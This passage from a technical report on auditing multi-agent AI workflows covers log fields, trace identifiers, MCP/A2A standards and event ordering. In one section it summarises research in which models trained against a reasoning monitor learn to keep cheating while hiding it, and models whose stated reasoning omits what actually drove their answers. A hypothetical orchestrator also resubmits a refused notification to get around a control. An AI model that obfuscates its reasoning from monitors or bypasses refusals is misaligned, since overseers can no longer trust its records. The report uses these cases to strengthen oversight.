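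Collecting all the records in one place creates new risks. *Agent-Native Applications* warns that the records may contain sensitive material, and suggests redacting them, limiting how long systems keep them, or storing summaries instead. In the board packet example, anyone who broke into the collector could read the company's unpublished figures and the customer's credit terms. And if the suppliers deleted their originals once the collector had copies, the whole history would depend on a single store, with a 5% chance of losing everything at *p* = 0.95.

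A collector can also look complete when it isn't. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests AI systems on questions where the user can't access some of the relevant evidence. The access controls work correctly, but the system may give an answer that appears complete. In preliminary runs, some models overstated how complete their answers were, and others were too cautious. An auditor who asked an AI assistant to summarise the collector's records could face this problem if the workflow vendor's records were missing or closed to her.

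For that reason, she needs to check the collector against its sources. According to *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), another IETF draft, a signed receipt for data access covers only an event that the party accessing the data chose to record. An earlier version of the draft compares the receipts with the source system's own activity count. If the database counted two queries and the collector had a receipt for only one, the auditor would know that evidence was missing, but not that anyone had done something wrong.

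Such checks add back some of the queries that the collector spared the auditor. If one of the nine feeds is faulty and she checks three of them at random, she has a one in three chance of picking the faulty one. Starting with the records that matter most to her question would be sensible.

The remaining arrangement attaches the evidence to the task. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), each agent does what it can of a task and passes on the rest in a signed message. The message contains the task identifier, the time, the sender and receiver, the result so far, the remaining work and a hash of the previous message. An auditor with the whole chain of messages could see who delegated what to whom without querying the agents.

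That format suits work passed from one system to the next, but Alice's orchestrator gives separate jobs to two agents and a workflow service, so the bundle needs branches that rejoin. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent return its result with the full chain of signed statements from its subcontractors, and that longer or branching chains repeat this at each stage. If the finance agent had delegated currency conversion to another agent, for example, its reply to the orchestrator would include that agent's statement as well as its own.

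Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, built a program that checks such evidence without contacting any live system. They tested it on 300 synthetic healthcare cases of four events each, with one bundle per event, or 1,200 in total. The program also rejected all 17 cases in a separate set with missing or faulty evidence. These results show that the checks can work on purpose-built cases, but not that several companies would produce usable bundles in practice.

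Besides the bundles, an auditor needs a trustworthy copy of the participants' public keys to verify their signatures, and sometimes bundles from earlier events. An accepted bundle doesn't prove that a message arrived unless it includes a receipt signed by the recipient, and it doesn't prove that the agents did the work correctly.

A travelling bundle also wouldn't show who opened the board packet the following week, because the bundle would be finished by then. Unless the agents encrypted or removed the finance agent's results, the bundle would expose them to the workflow vendor, which doesn't need them to send four notices.

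If both the bundle and the logs are lost, very little remains. Nian and colleagues tested a method for identifying which agent wrote each part of a finished text. An auditor checks signals in the text against a registry. With all other identifying information removed, the method achieved 21.51–24.45% attribution across three protocols, compared with 0–4.17% for existing methods. Even when it succeeds, it identifies the agent that wrote the text but not who gave that agent its instructions.

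### How to measure the number

A short search found no published count of the log stores, custodians or discoveries that auditors needed for tasks in a real deployment. The four platforms in Acciarri and Sullivan's example are business systems, and the board packet's figure of nine stores is an assumption. Acciarri and Sullivan note that agents built with Salesforce, SAP, Oracle and Workday tools expose different data about their activity, so a count from one company may not apply to another.

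They suggest that companies ask themselves whether they could reconstruct a randomly chosen agent transaction from beginning to end. A study could test this by taking random samples of completed tasks from several organisations, with separate samples for tasks that stayed inside one organisation and tasks that involved suppliers. Auditors who had taken no part in the work would receive each task's final output and a fixed list of questions, then try to reconstruct what happened.

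For each task, they would record:

- the stores they queried, and which of these they had to discover
- the custodians they asked, and any that refused or did not reply
- the hours they worked and the days they waited
- the steps they could not resolve

The results should include tasks for which a supplier withheld its logs, because leaving them out would make reconstruction look easier than it is. The study would also need a time limit for each task, since an auditor can almost always keep looking.

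The auditors might be confident about a history that is wrong. To find out how often that happens, the researchers could include some tasks of their own, hide the complete records from the auditors until the end, and then count the wrong joins. Having two auditors independently reconstruct the same real task would also help, although both could make the same mistake.

The researchers could repeat the exercise after a week, a month and six months, using different tasks of the same kind. This would show how quickly each type of record disappears and whether losses tend to occur together, and would replace the assumed values of *p* with measured ones. About 100 tasks would be enough to estimate, to within roughly ten percentage points, the share that auditors could fully reconstruct. Comparing platforms would require more tasks.

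AI systems might read some of the logs for an auditor. In *EAIR* (2026), an auditing agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol examined 100 traces from seven agent frameworks. Every trace contained at least one step with no explicit recipient, and the researchers told the agent to treat those recipients as unknown rather than guess from the order in which the agents spoke. Because the traces came from an existing collection, the test doesn't show how many stores or custodians an auditor would have to approach. It suggests that some steps may still have unknown recipients even after an auditor has gathered all the available logs.

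Sampling from an organisation's list of tasks would miss work by agents that nobody had listed. The researchers could find some of this work by also sampling finished documents, payments and sent messages, then asking whether an agent had helped produce them. That would take longer, and the organisation probably wouldn't know the answer in some cases.

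## What must each system write down?

An auditor can find every log store for a task and still reach no conclusion, because the entries leave out facts she needs. For example, the finance agent's log might show that the agent called a query tool but not the query. Nian and colleagues work out what a record should contain by starting from the conclusion an auditor must be able to give, which they call the audit verdict and write as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*). Each of the five parts depends on a different property of the record.

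| Part of the verdict | Property of the record | What the auditor asks about the board packet |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, the action | Action recoverability | What did the workflow service send, and to whom? |
| *c*, the context | Lifecycle coverage | Was this the first attempt, or a retry after a refusal? |
| *ν*, compliance | Policy checkability | Did the notice follow the rule about who may see the packet? |
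| *r*, responsibility | Responsibility attribution | Which agent or person caused the notice? |
| *σ*, integrity | Evidence integrity | Could anyone have changed the entry since? |

A record can do well on most of these and still mislead if it leaves out refused requests. Suppose the workflow service refused to notify the fourth person because she was not on the committee, and the orchestrator then resubmitted the request with her listed as a guest reviewer. A log of only successful notices would be accurate about the notice she received, but an auditor reading it would not learn that the orchestrator had bypassed a control.

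Nian and colleagues argue that other candidate properties either reduce to these five or, like privacy, limit how a company may collect evidence. They argue this informally and accept that new kinds of agent, such as robots, might require a sixth property.

### Scoring the board packet

In their appendix, Nian and colleagues define measures that compare the record with what actually happened. Let *S* be the set of steps that matter to policy. For each step *s*, *F*(*s*) is the set of fields about it that an auditor can recover from all the entries together, and *N*(*s*) is the smallest set she needs to reconstruct the step's outward effect.

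Suppose the board packet took twelve such steps:

| Step | In the record? | Full chain back to Alice? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice approves the use of third-quarter figures | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The orchestrator gives the query to the finance agent | Yes | Yes |
| 3. The finance agent runs the query | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The orchestrator gives the drafting to the drafting agent | Yes | Yes |
| 5. The drafting agent starts a sub-agent to check footnotes | No | No |
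| 6. The sub-agent opens a copy of last quarter's packet | No | No |
| 7. The drafting agent saves the draft | Yes | Yes |
| 8. The orchestrator asks for the committee to be notified | Yes | Yes |
| 9–12. The workflow service sends four notices | Yes | No |

The drafting vendor logs nothing about sub-agents, and this one's own log disappeared with its temporary environment. The workflow vendor's log shows the four notices, but nothing in it ties them to the orchestrator's request. The scores are then:

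| Measure | Definition | Board packet |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | Steps in *S* with at least one field in *F*(*s*), divided by all steps in *S* | 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83 |
| Record fidelity | The share of *N*(*s*) that is also in *F*(*s*), averaged over the covered steps | (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.80 |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | Observed segments divided by all segments | 6 ÷ 7 = 0.86 |
| Gap burden | Total length of the unobserved segments | 2 steps |
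| Structural policy decidability rate | Rules that the record can settle, divided by all rules | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 |
| Attribution completeness | Steps in *S* with the full responsibility chain recovered, divided by all steps in *S* | 6 ÷ 12 = 0.50 |

The fidelity score assumes that an auditor needs four fields for each notice (recipient, time, text and linked document) and that the workflow vendor keeps only the first two. The other six covered steps have every field an auditor needs.

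A segment is an unbroken run of steps in the same phase of the work. The packet has seven segments: the approval, the first handoff, the query, the second handoff, the footnote check, the saving of the draft and the notification. Only the footnote check is missing, so phase coverage is six out of seven, or 0.86. The gap burden is two steps, or 40 seconds if the company measures gaps by time. Nian and colleagues report both numbers because phase coverage would still be 0.86 if the missing segment had contained 200 steps.

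For the decidability rate, suppose the company has four rules. The finance agent may query only third-quarter figures, and notices may go only to committee members. Alice must approve the draft before anyone receives a notice, and no agent may open an earlier packet. The record settles the first two rules. It can't settle the third because no entry shows whether Alice approved the draft, or the fourth because the sub-agent's work is missing. A rule counts as settled even if the record shows it was broken, so a company could break every rule and still score 1.0.

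These measures treat all steps alike. If a task has 1,000 relevant steps and the record omits only the one that leaked a customer's credit terms, action coverage is 0.999.

Measuring coverage also requires knowing what really happened. An auditor who had only the logs would see ten steps, find all ten in the record and conclude that coverage was perfect, even if other steps were never logged. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that a missing phase may similarly mean either that nothing happened or that nobody recorded it. Entries that mark the start and end of each phase would help, as would test tasks with known steps, which a company could run before it relies on a vendor's logs.

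There are no published scores for agents in ordinary use. Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source projects and found 617 security weaknesses, but this is only indirect evidence, because a security weakness is not a missing log entry. They have better evidence that detailed logging adds little delay. Their program, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs and records the tool, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision to allow or block the call. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, far less than a language model takes to respond. Aegis captured the immediate caller but not the whole chain back to the person, so it would have helped least with attribution, where the board packet scores 0.50.

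### What a missing field makes impossible

Alice's approval of the draft illustrates Nian and colleagues' Proposition 1. If at least one field that a rule *π* requires is missing from every step whose entry could help decide the rule, the result is ⊥, meaning that the record cannot decide it.

To check that Alice approved the draft before the notices went out, an auditor needs the time of the approval and the time of the first notice. Suppose the nine log stores hold 10,000 entries about the packet, but none has a field for approvals. Those entries would be the same whether Alice approved the draft at 10:45 or never saw it. Adding more entries would help only if one of them recorded the time of her approval.

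The proof is short because it follows from the definition. A rule is decidable only if the recovered fields together include every field the rule requires. Nian and colleagues say the result isn't deep. In practice, it means a company should write its rules first, list the fields each one needs, and then check that some system records each field.

Their definition is too strict for rules with several parts. Suppose one rule requires notices to go only to committee members and only after Alice's approval. If the record has no approval field, the formal result is "undecidable", even when a notice has gone to an outsider and already broken the rule. Splitting the rule in two avoids this problem.

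It also helps to write a field even when it has no value. An entry with "approved by: nobody" is evidence that the system looked for an approval and found none. If the field is missing, a reader can't tell whether the system found no approval or never records approvals.

Alice's company could ask its vendors about all this before signing a contract. Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, a one-page disclosure with one question about each of the five properties and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing.

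### The fields in one proposed format

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a common format for agents' logs. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that Sharif submitted to the IETF as an individual, and it is not an adopted standard. Version 01, from August 2026, makes twelve fields mandatory and another fifteen optional. The finance agent's revenue query might produce this entry, with the long values shortened:

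| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `record_id` | 3f9a1c52… | A random identifier for this entry |
| `timestamp` | 2026-10-06T10:31:02.000Z | When the event occurred |
| `agent_id` | urn:agent:finance.vendor.example | Which agent acted |
| `agent_version` | 4.2.0 | The version of its software |
| `session_id` | 81d0e6b7… | The agent's current session |
| `action_type` | tool_call | One of seven types, including decisions, delegations and errors |
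| `action_detail` | tool_name: run_query; parameters_hash: 9d41c7… | The tool, and a fingerprint of the arguments |
| `outcome` | success | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated |
| `trust_level` | L2 | How well others have verified the agent's identity, from L0 to L4 |
| `record_phase` | pre_execution | Whether the system wrote the entry before, during or after the action |
| `parent_record_id` | b27d40f8… | The previous entry in this session |
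| `prev_hash` | 5b0ce9a2… | A fingerprint of that entry |
| `recording_component` (optional) | urn:gateway:vendor.example | What wrote the entry, if not the agent |

The most useful addition in version 01 is `record_phase`. An entry written after a query can't show that anything checked the query beforehand, so the draft requires a system to record a denial before the action would have run. The field also changes the meaning of `outcome`. In this sample, "success" means that the agent had permission to go ahead, and only a later entry would show whether the query worked. An auditor who overlooked the phase could count a query that never finished as completed.

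Sharif recommends that a component other than the agent write the log entries from trust level L2 upward, because an agent that keeps its own log can leave things out. The finance vendor would probably run both the agent and this component, so the separation protects better against a faulty agent than against a dishonest vendor.

The format protects privacy by keeping fingerprints instead of content. A company that wants to keep the query itself must store it elsewhere under the same `record_id`. If the finance vendor deleted that second store after 30 days, its log would still show that a query ran, but an auditor would have to get the query's text from the database. The protection is weaker for short, predictable values, because anyone who suspects that a field contains a particular email address can compute that address's fingerprint and compare the two.

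Alice doesn't appear anywhere in the sample. The draft has a field for a person who intervenes in or overrides an agent's action, but no dedicated field for the person who requested a task or approved it in advance. Its `authorization` field records a method, such as a bearer token, but not which token was used. By Proposition 1, an auditor could not determine from the standard fields alone whether Alice had approved the query. A vendor could add a field for this to `action_detail`, but another vendor might name it differently.

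### Would these fields connect two companies' logs?

Suppose Alice's company and the finance vendor both adopt the format, and the orchestrator again sends the finance agent two jobs 30 seconds apart, one for the board packet and one for the credit review. For each job, the orchestrator writes a delegation entry with the finance agent's identifier and a fingerprint of the job description. The finance agent opens two sessions, each with a new `session_id`. The first entry in each session has an empty `parent_record_id`, as the draft requires.

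The auditor now has two delegations and two sessions, and no mandatory field links each delegation to its session. She could compare the fingerprint of each job description with the optional `input_hash` in the finance agent's entries. That works if the vendor filled in the field and both systems fingerprinted exactly the same text, since even one space added by the vendor's software would change the fingerprint.

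The draft comes close to a solution in its rules for an agent that splits its work into parallel paths. Each path needs its own session, and the delegation entry must refer to the new session, but the draft's list of delegation fields doesn't include one for this reference. Sharif suggests using the delegation entries as synchronisation points to compare times across agents. With two delegations to the same agent so close together, the auditor would again have to guess from timestamps.

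The format therefore lets her check one agent's session in detail but does not reliably connect sessions at different companies. Two more fields would help a lot: an identifier for the whole task, and a reference to the entry in the calling system that caused the current entry. They would work only if every system passed the values on.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (AI-Auth), a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), has some of what Sharif's draft lacks. It lists the minimum that every audit entry must contain.

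| What an auditor needs | *Agent Audit Trail* | AI-Auth |
|---|---|---|
| Person or system the agent acts for | No dedicated field | Required when there is one |
| Arguments of the call | Fingerprint | Not in the minimum |
| Decision to allow or deny | Yes, if the system writes an entry beforehand | Required |
| Link within one session | Required | Not in the minimum |
| Link between systems | No task-wide identifier | Transaction or request identifier |

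The last row needs caution because a request identifier might cover only one call. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that operators be able to reconstruct a task across service boundaries, but the minimum doesn't require one identifier for the whole task. An IETF working group has adopted their draft and replaced it with a successor, so it is further along than Sharif's, though both are still drafts.

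### Deciding in advance what the records must prove

Even a full set of fields won't settle a vague claim such as "Our agents are safe", because no field could confirm or refute it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) extends the framework of *Auditable Agents* from single actions to claims about many actions. A claim is auditable if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds.

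Zhao and colleagues give the example of a firm that says "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Each email must fall within an approval that a signed-in person gave beforehand, and the approval must specify the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The evidence comes from three logs, one written by the agent, one by the authorization server and one by the mail gateway.

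For one email, all three logs match, so it met the policy. For another, the agent's chat window logged that a user clicked to confirm, and the gateway delivered the message, but the authorization server's log has no approval for it. If that log is complete, this single email contradicts the claim about March. A third email can't be judged either way because the server lost its log for the hour it was sent.

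Zhao and colleagues set three conditions for supporting such a claim. The first is coverage, meaning evidence that no action is missing from the record. To see why it is needed, suppose the workflow vendor's log lists three notices, all properly approved. The service may have sent only those three, or it may have sent a fourth and left it out of the log. An auditor who reads only that log can't tell which happened, so no reliable rule can let her declare the claim supported.

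She needs a record from a second writer, such as the mail server at Alice's company, if every notice has to pass through it. That server is independent of the workflow vendor, but its record would be less useful to a customer suing Alice's company, because the company controls the server.

The second condition ties the approval to the arguments of the call. Suppose Alice clicked "Notify the audit committee". Her click might show that she wanted a notification, but not which addresses she approved. If the authorization server had instead recorded her approval of three named addresses, an auditor could compare them with the four in the workflow log and find the extra one. According to Zhao and colleagues, the AI-Auth successor has the same gap as its predecessor, because its minimum fields include the requested action but leave out arguments such as the recipient.

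Binding approvals this tightly makes them hard to give in advance. The finance agent writes its query during the task, so Alice can't approve the exact text when she makes her request at 10:02. Asking her to approve every call would probably train her to click without reading. Zhao and colleagues would instead let one approval cover a defined batch. Alice's approval could, for example, limit the finance agent to revenue tables and the third quarter, and a program could check each query against those limits.

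The third condition separates integrity from completeness. Signatures and hash chains can show that nobody altered the entries an auditor received, but not that the log was ever complete.

Under these conditions, disproving a claim takes much less evidence than supporting one. One unapproved notice is enough to refute "Alice approved every notice", provided the log of approvals is complete. To support that claim, the auditor must account for every notice.

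Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is untested and that the emails in the example are invented. A proper test would plant known violations, delete some of the records, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict, including a correct "undecidable". The method also doesn't cover how to assign responsibility when agents delegate to other agents in a chain. For the board packet, auditors could use it to establish that the fourth notice had no approval, but not whether the orchestrator or the workflow service was to blame.

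### Does the model's reasoning belong in the record?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text might explain the fourth address. If the orchestrator had written that it was adding a recipient because she received last quarter's packet, the auditor would know where to look next. None of the twelve mandatory fields in Sharif's format would give the auditor that lead. The format allows reasoning only as an optional fingerprint, which can't help an auditor who doesn't have the text.

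*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes experiments in which one model monitored another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when the researchers trained the monitored model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it could learn to keep cheating without writing about it. A company that penalised agents for incriminating reasoning in their logs could make those logs unreliable in the same way.

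Plausible reasoning can also omit the real cause of a model's answer, even when nobody has trained the model to hide it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and a multiple-choice hint is a simpler influence than anything in a board packet, so the percentages may not carry over.

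An auditor should therefore treat reasoning as a source of leads. If the orchestrator wrote that it took the address from last quarter's packet, she can check whether it opened that packet and whether the address was there. If she has the original prompt and model version, she could also rerun the step several times with the old packet and several times without it to see whether the address still appears. Zhao and colleagues go further, arguing that none of these records can establish a person's intent, since a logged approval doesn't show what the approver understood.

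Keeping reasoning text is also risky, because it may repeat the unpublished figures and credit terms that the rest of the record replaces with fingerprints. A company could keep it for a shorter time, in a separate store with tighter access. For the fourth address, a plain field that records where each recipient came from would be easier to keep and check than reasoning text.

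## How are records from different systems joined and put in order?

Engineers already follow one request through many programs with a method called distributed tracing, which uses something close to the two fields missing from Sharif's format. A common format for it is the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard *Trace Context* (2021). An auditor could use it to rebuild the calls behind the board packet, as long as every system passed on two numbers.

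### What the header carries

A program that calls another over the web sends headers with its request. These are short labelled values, separate from the content. Trace Context defines one called `traceparent`. When the orchestrator gives the drafting agent its job, the header might be:

`traceparent: 00-7c1e5a90b3d24f68a1c07e9d52b6f834-b29c4e4417d0a6f3-01`

| Part | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
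| Version | 00 | The version of the format |
| Trace identifier | 7c1e… | A number shared by every operation in the trace |
| Parent identifier | b29c… | The caller's own span |
| Flags | 01 | The caller may have recorded this request |

A span is one timed operation within a trace, such as a single query. A system that receives the header starts a span with a new identifier and records the caller's span as its parent. In every request it sends, it replaces the parent identifier with its own span's identifier and keeps the trace identifier unchanged. If no header arrives, the system starts a new trace and generates both the trace identifier and the span identifier.

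If every system did this for the board packet, their spans would fit together as follows, with identifiers cut to two characters:

| System | Its span | Its parent |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | a1 | None |
| Orchestrator | b2 | a1 |
| Finance agent | c3 | b2 |
| Finance database | d4 | c3 |
| Drafting agent | e5 | b2 |
| Document store | f6 | e5 |
| Workflow service | a7 | b2 |

The authorization server and the language model would add further spans below those of the systems that called them.

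To rebuild the tree, an auditor collects every span with trace identifier 7c1e, finds the one without a parent, and attaches each of the others to its parent. She doesn't need clocks or user names. Alice's credit review began as a separate message, so it would have its own trace identifier, and its query could no longer end up in the board packet just because it reached the database first.

Trace Context has a companion header, `tracestate`, where tracing products store their own data. When a product's systems handle the same request twice, the later entry overwrites the earlier one, so the header may not list every system the request has visited.

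### Where the board packet loses the header

The finance agent's vendor might start a new trace so that outsiders can't connect its requests. W3C allows this, although it calls the privacy risk theoretical and asks vendors to restart traces as rarely as possible. The finance agent and the database would then appear in a separate trace, with no visible connection to Alice. The vendor could preserve the connection by saving the old identifiers in its first span. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies tracing tools and common field names, has a field for such links.

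Software that sits between two agents can accidentally drop the `traceparent` header. In February 2026, the developer syn-zhu (2026) submitted a fix for kagent, an open-source system for running agents, because its controller discarded headers, including this one, on the way to the agents.

The workflow service may put each request in a queue, where it waits until another program collects it. As TianPan.co's *Distributed Tracing Across Agent Service Boundaries* (2026) explains, no web request exists at that point to carry the header, so the collecting program starts a new trace. The four notices would be in one trace and the orchestrator's request in another. The vendor can prevent this by storing the header's value in the queued message.

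Sampling causes a different problem, because the header gets through but a system discards its span. The flag at the end of the header passes on the caller's sampling decision, but W3C treats it only as a recommendation, since a busy receiver may have to record less and a hostile caller could set the flag on every request. If the drafting vendor discards span e5 and the document store keeps f6, the auditor finds that f6's parent is missing from every log. She still knows which trace f6 belongs to and that another system made the call, so she can ask the drafting vendor about it.

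If the drafting agent did no tracing, its absence from the record would be harder to detect. Trace Context allows such a service to forward the header unchanged. If the agent did so, the document store would record the orchestrator's span, b2, as its parent, and the tree would look complete without the drafting agent.

A trace can end without any failure. If Alice stops work on Tuesday and continues on her phone on Wednesday, her new message arrives without a header, so the chat interface starts a new trace.

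### What the agent standards require in late 2026

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define shared names for things like model calls, tool calls and agents' steps. They describe what a span should contain, but systems still use Trace Context's identifiers to link spans across systems. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development". The project has moved the conventions to their own repository, which had no official release as of 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026).

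Some field names have changed between versions of the conventions. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so two vendors on different versions could record the same model provider under different field names. The conventions also don't require a vendor's software to produce these fields.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for AI applications to call outside tools, and the finance agent might use it to query the database. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the current version, which came out on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` in a block of metadata that accompanies each call. The metadata is a better place for them than a web header because MCP can also connect two programs on one machine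 without a web request. The caller may omit these values, but any it includes must follow the W3C formats. By contrast, a server must reject a call that omits the protocol version.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the trace fields among the minor changes. Some of the major changes remove information an auditor might have used instead. The core protocol no longer includes session identifiers, and a server must not assume that calls over one connection belong to the same conversation. Each call has a request identifier, but it only has to differ from those of the sender's other unanswered requests, so a later call can reuse it. If the connection breaks before an answer arrives, the client has to repeat the call under a new request identifier. The database could then log two queries for a single decision by the finance agent.

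A server that has to keep information between calls now gives the client a reference, which the client sends back as an ordinary argument in later calls. An auditor could use this reference to link the calls, unless the log keeps only a fingerprint of the arguments, as Sharif's format does.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal for the trace fields mostly documented existing practice, because traces would break if developers used different names for the fields. With shared names, a trace should run from the application through the server to whatever the server calls next, and appear as one tree (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Support varies by package and version. According to Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, version 2 of MCP's Python package carries the trace fields automatically, but servers on version 1 need patches. The Ruby package, described in Model Context Protocol's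 *Server Context*, leaves the fields unchanged, but a developer has to connect them to a tracing tool.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers work that one agent hands to another, such as the orchestrator's request for a draft. Under the A2A specification, an agent that creates a task for a request must give the task a unique `taskId` and return that ID to the caller. The `taskId` identifies only that agent's part of the work. The caller cannot choose the value, so the orchestrator cannot give the finance agent and the drafting agent the same one. An agent can also answer a simple request without creating a task.

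A2A has an optional `contextId` for grouping related work, but an agent may refuse the caller's value. Early A2A guidance also recommends passing on the W3C trace headers, which some software already does. AG2's *Tracing Remote Agents* describes a framework that puts the caller's and the receiver's spans in one trace, and Aion has published an A2A extension for the same purpose. Aion's extension sends trace information only towards the receiver, so the companies running the caller and the receiver still need to compare their logs afterwards.

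Longer chains require translating identifiers at each step. In MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, every broker (an agent that passes work to others) creates its own `taskId` and `contextId`. The broker in the middle keeps a mapping between the identifiers on either side of it. The original client never sees the identifiers further down the chain, so an auditor who starts with Alice's request needs that mapping to trace it. MuleSoft's conversation memory would be a poor substitute, because it omits tool calls and lasts 24 hours by default and 30 days at most.

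| Standard | What crosses the boundary | Is it required? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | The identifiers in Trace Context | No |
| MCP, July 2026 version | Request identifier | Yes, but values can recur |
| MCP, July 2026 version | Trace Context, in the metadata | No |
| A2A | `taskId`, chosen by the receiver | Yes, if the receiver creates a task |
| A2A | `contextId` | Optional for the caller |
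| A2A | Trace Context, in web headers | Recommended in early guidance |

No identifier that these standards require stays the same from Alice's request to the last notice.

### Why a trace identifier is not a task identifier

The documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, defines a session as a complete interaction with a user and a trace as one cycle of request and response. A task can last longer than either. Because of the breaks described above, the board packet has at least four traces: Alice's request on Tuesday, the finance vendor's restarted trace, the queued notices, and the changes on Wednesday. A single trace can also contain two tasks, as it would if Alice had asked for the board packet and the credit review in one message.

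The task therefore needs its own identifier that travels beside the trace. Programs can carry it in `baggage`, a set of names and values passed along with the trace headers. Outshift by Cisco gives an example that passes a session identifier this way, and a proposal from Kube Agentic Networking does the same with user and agent identifiers. Baggage can reach every supplier, so a random number would be safer than Alice's name. McGuinness's Mission could supply one.

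Even then, the chat interface has to find Tuesday's identifier when Alice writes on Wednesday. If she writes "Change the revenue chart", a program has to determine whether she means the board packet or the credit review. A "continue this task" button would be more reliable than guessing from her wording.

Neither kind of identifier proves who sent it. Anyone who can call a service can put any value in the header, and W3C warns that an attacker could forge matching trace identifiers to make monitoring data unusable. A software bug can do similar damage. Suppose the finance agent stores the header from the board packet and mistakenly reuses it for the credit review. The credit query now has the packet's trace identifier, so an auditor's exact search puts it in the wrong task. MCP's client names offer no protection, because senders report their own names and the protocol doesn't verify them.

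An auditor can catch some forgeries by comparing the logs at both ends of a call. If the workflow service received a request whose parent is span b2, the orchestrator's log should contain a matching call made during b2. A stranger who copied the header would leave no such entry. This check would miss the finance agent's bug, because the finance agent did make the call.

### Before, after, or neither

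A tree of calls doesn't put every event in order. The orchestrator might have the drafting agent prepare the layout while the finance agent runs its query, and both spans would have the same parent. Sorting by timestamp works only if the clocks agree. Leslie Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), defined an order that needs no clocks. An event *a* happened before an event *b*, written *a* → *b*, in any of these cases:

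1. Both events occurred in the same process, meaning a program that does one thing at a time, and *a* came first.
2. *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt.
3. There is another event *c* such that *a* → *c* and *c* → *b*.

If neither *a* → *b* nor *b* → *a* holds, the events are concurrent, meaning that no chain of messages and steps leads from one to the other. Concurrent events may have occurred at different times.

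For the board packet, the orchestrator sent the finance agent a job, the agent received it and then sent a query, and the database received the query. By the third rule, the orchestrator's handoff happened before the query ran, whatever the three clocks showed. Every correct parent pointer gives an auditor one of these message links. She can also use A2A to establish order, because an agent that streams updates about a task must deliver them in the order it generated them.

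Lamport's relation shows that one event could have influenced another, but not that it caused it. The orchestrator sent the board-packet job before the credit-review job, but sending one didn't cause it to send the other. The first rule must also be applied carefully, because a log store may combine entries from many processes. If the finance agent handles both jobs at once, the order of two lines in its log may reflect only which one the system wrote to disk first.

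Lamport also showed how programs could number their events to respect this order. Each process keeps a counter, increases it at every event and sends its value with each message, and the receiver moves its own counter past that value. If *a* → *b*, then *a* has the smaller number, but *a* can also have the smaller number when the two events are concurrent. Later schemes called vector clocks keep a separate counter for every process, which makes it possible to distinguish these cases but requires sending more data with each message.

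### An answer that arrives before the call

Suppose the document store's clock runs 800 milliseconds behind the drafting agent's. When the agent saves the draft, the two logs contain these times:

| Event | Whose clock | Logged time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent sends the draft | Drafting agent | 10:44:05.000 |
| 2. The store receives it | Document store | 10:44:04.240 |
| 3. The store sends a confirmation | Document store | 10:44:04.400 |
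| 4. The agent receives the confirmation | Drafting agent | 10:44:05.240 |

Sorting the events by time puts the store's confirmation of the save 600 milliseconds before the agent sends anything. But the parent pointer shows that events 2 and 3 belong to the agent's call, so the true order must be 1 → 2 → 3 → 4.

The auditor can also estimate the clock error. Suppose the store's clock is *d* milliseconds behind the agent's. The store can't have received the draft before the agent sent it, so *d* must be at least 760. The agent can't have received the confirmation before the store sent it, so *d* can be at most 840. If the two messages took equally long to travel, *d* is the midpoint, 800. Adding 800 milliseconds to the store's times puts the receipt at 10:44:05.040 and the confirmation at 10:44:05.200, each accurate to within 40 milliseconds on the agent's clock. The two logs now share one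 time scale, though the agent's clock may also be wrong.

The auditor should repeat this with other calls from around the same time, since each one may narrow the range. She shouldn't apply one correction to a whole day, because clocks drift and computers sometimes reset them. A call with no logged reply gives her only one of the two limits.

Some pairs of events can't be put in order by any correction. Suppose the chat interface logged Alice's approval of the draft at 10:50:03.100, and the workflow service logged its first notice at 10:50:03.400. The orchestrator had sent its request a second earlier, without waiting for her. No message leads from either event to the other, and the auditor knows only that the two clocks may differ by up to 800 milliseconds in either direction. The notice could have gone out anywhere from 500 milliseconds before the approval to 1,100 milliseconds after it.

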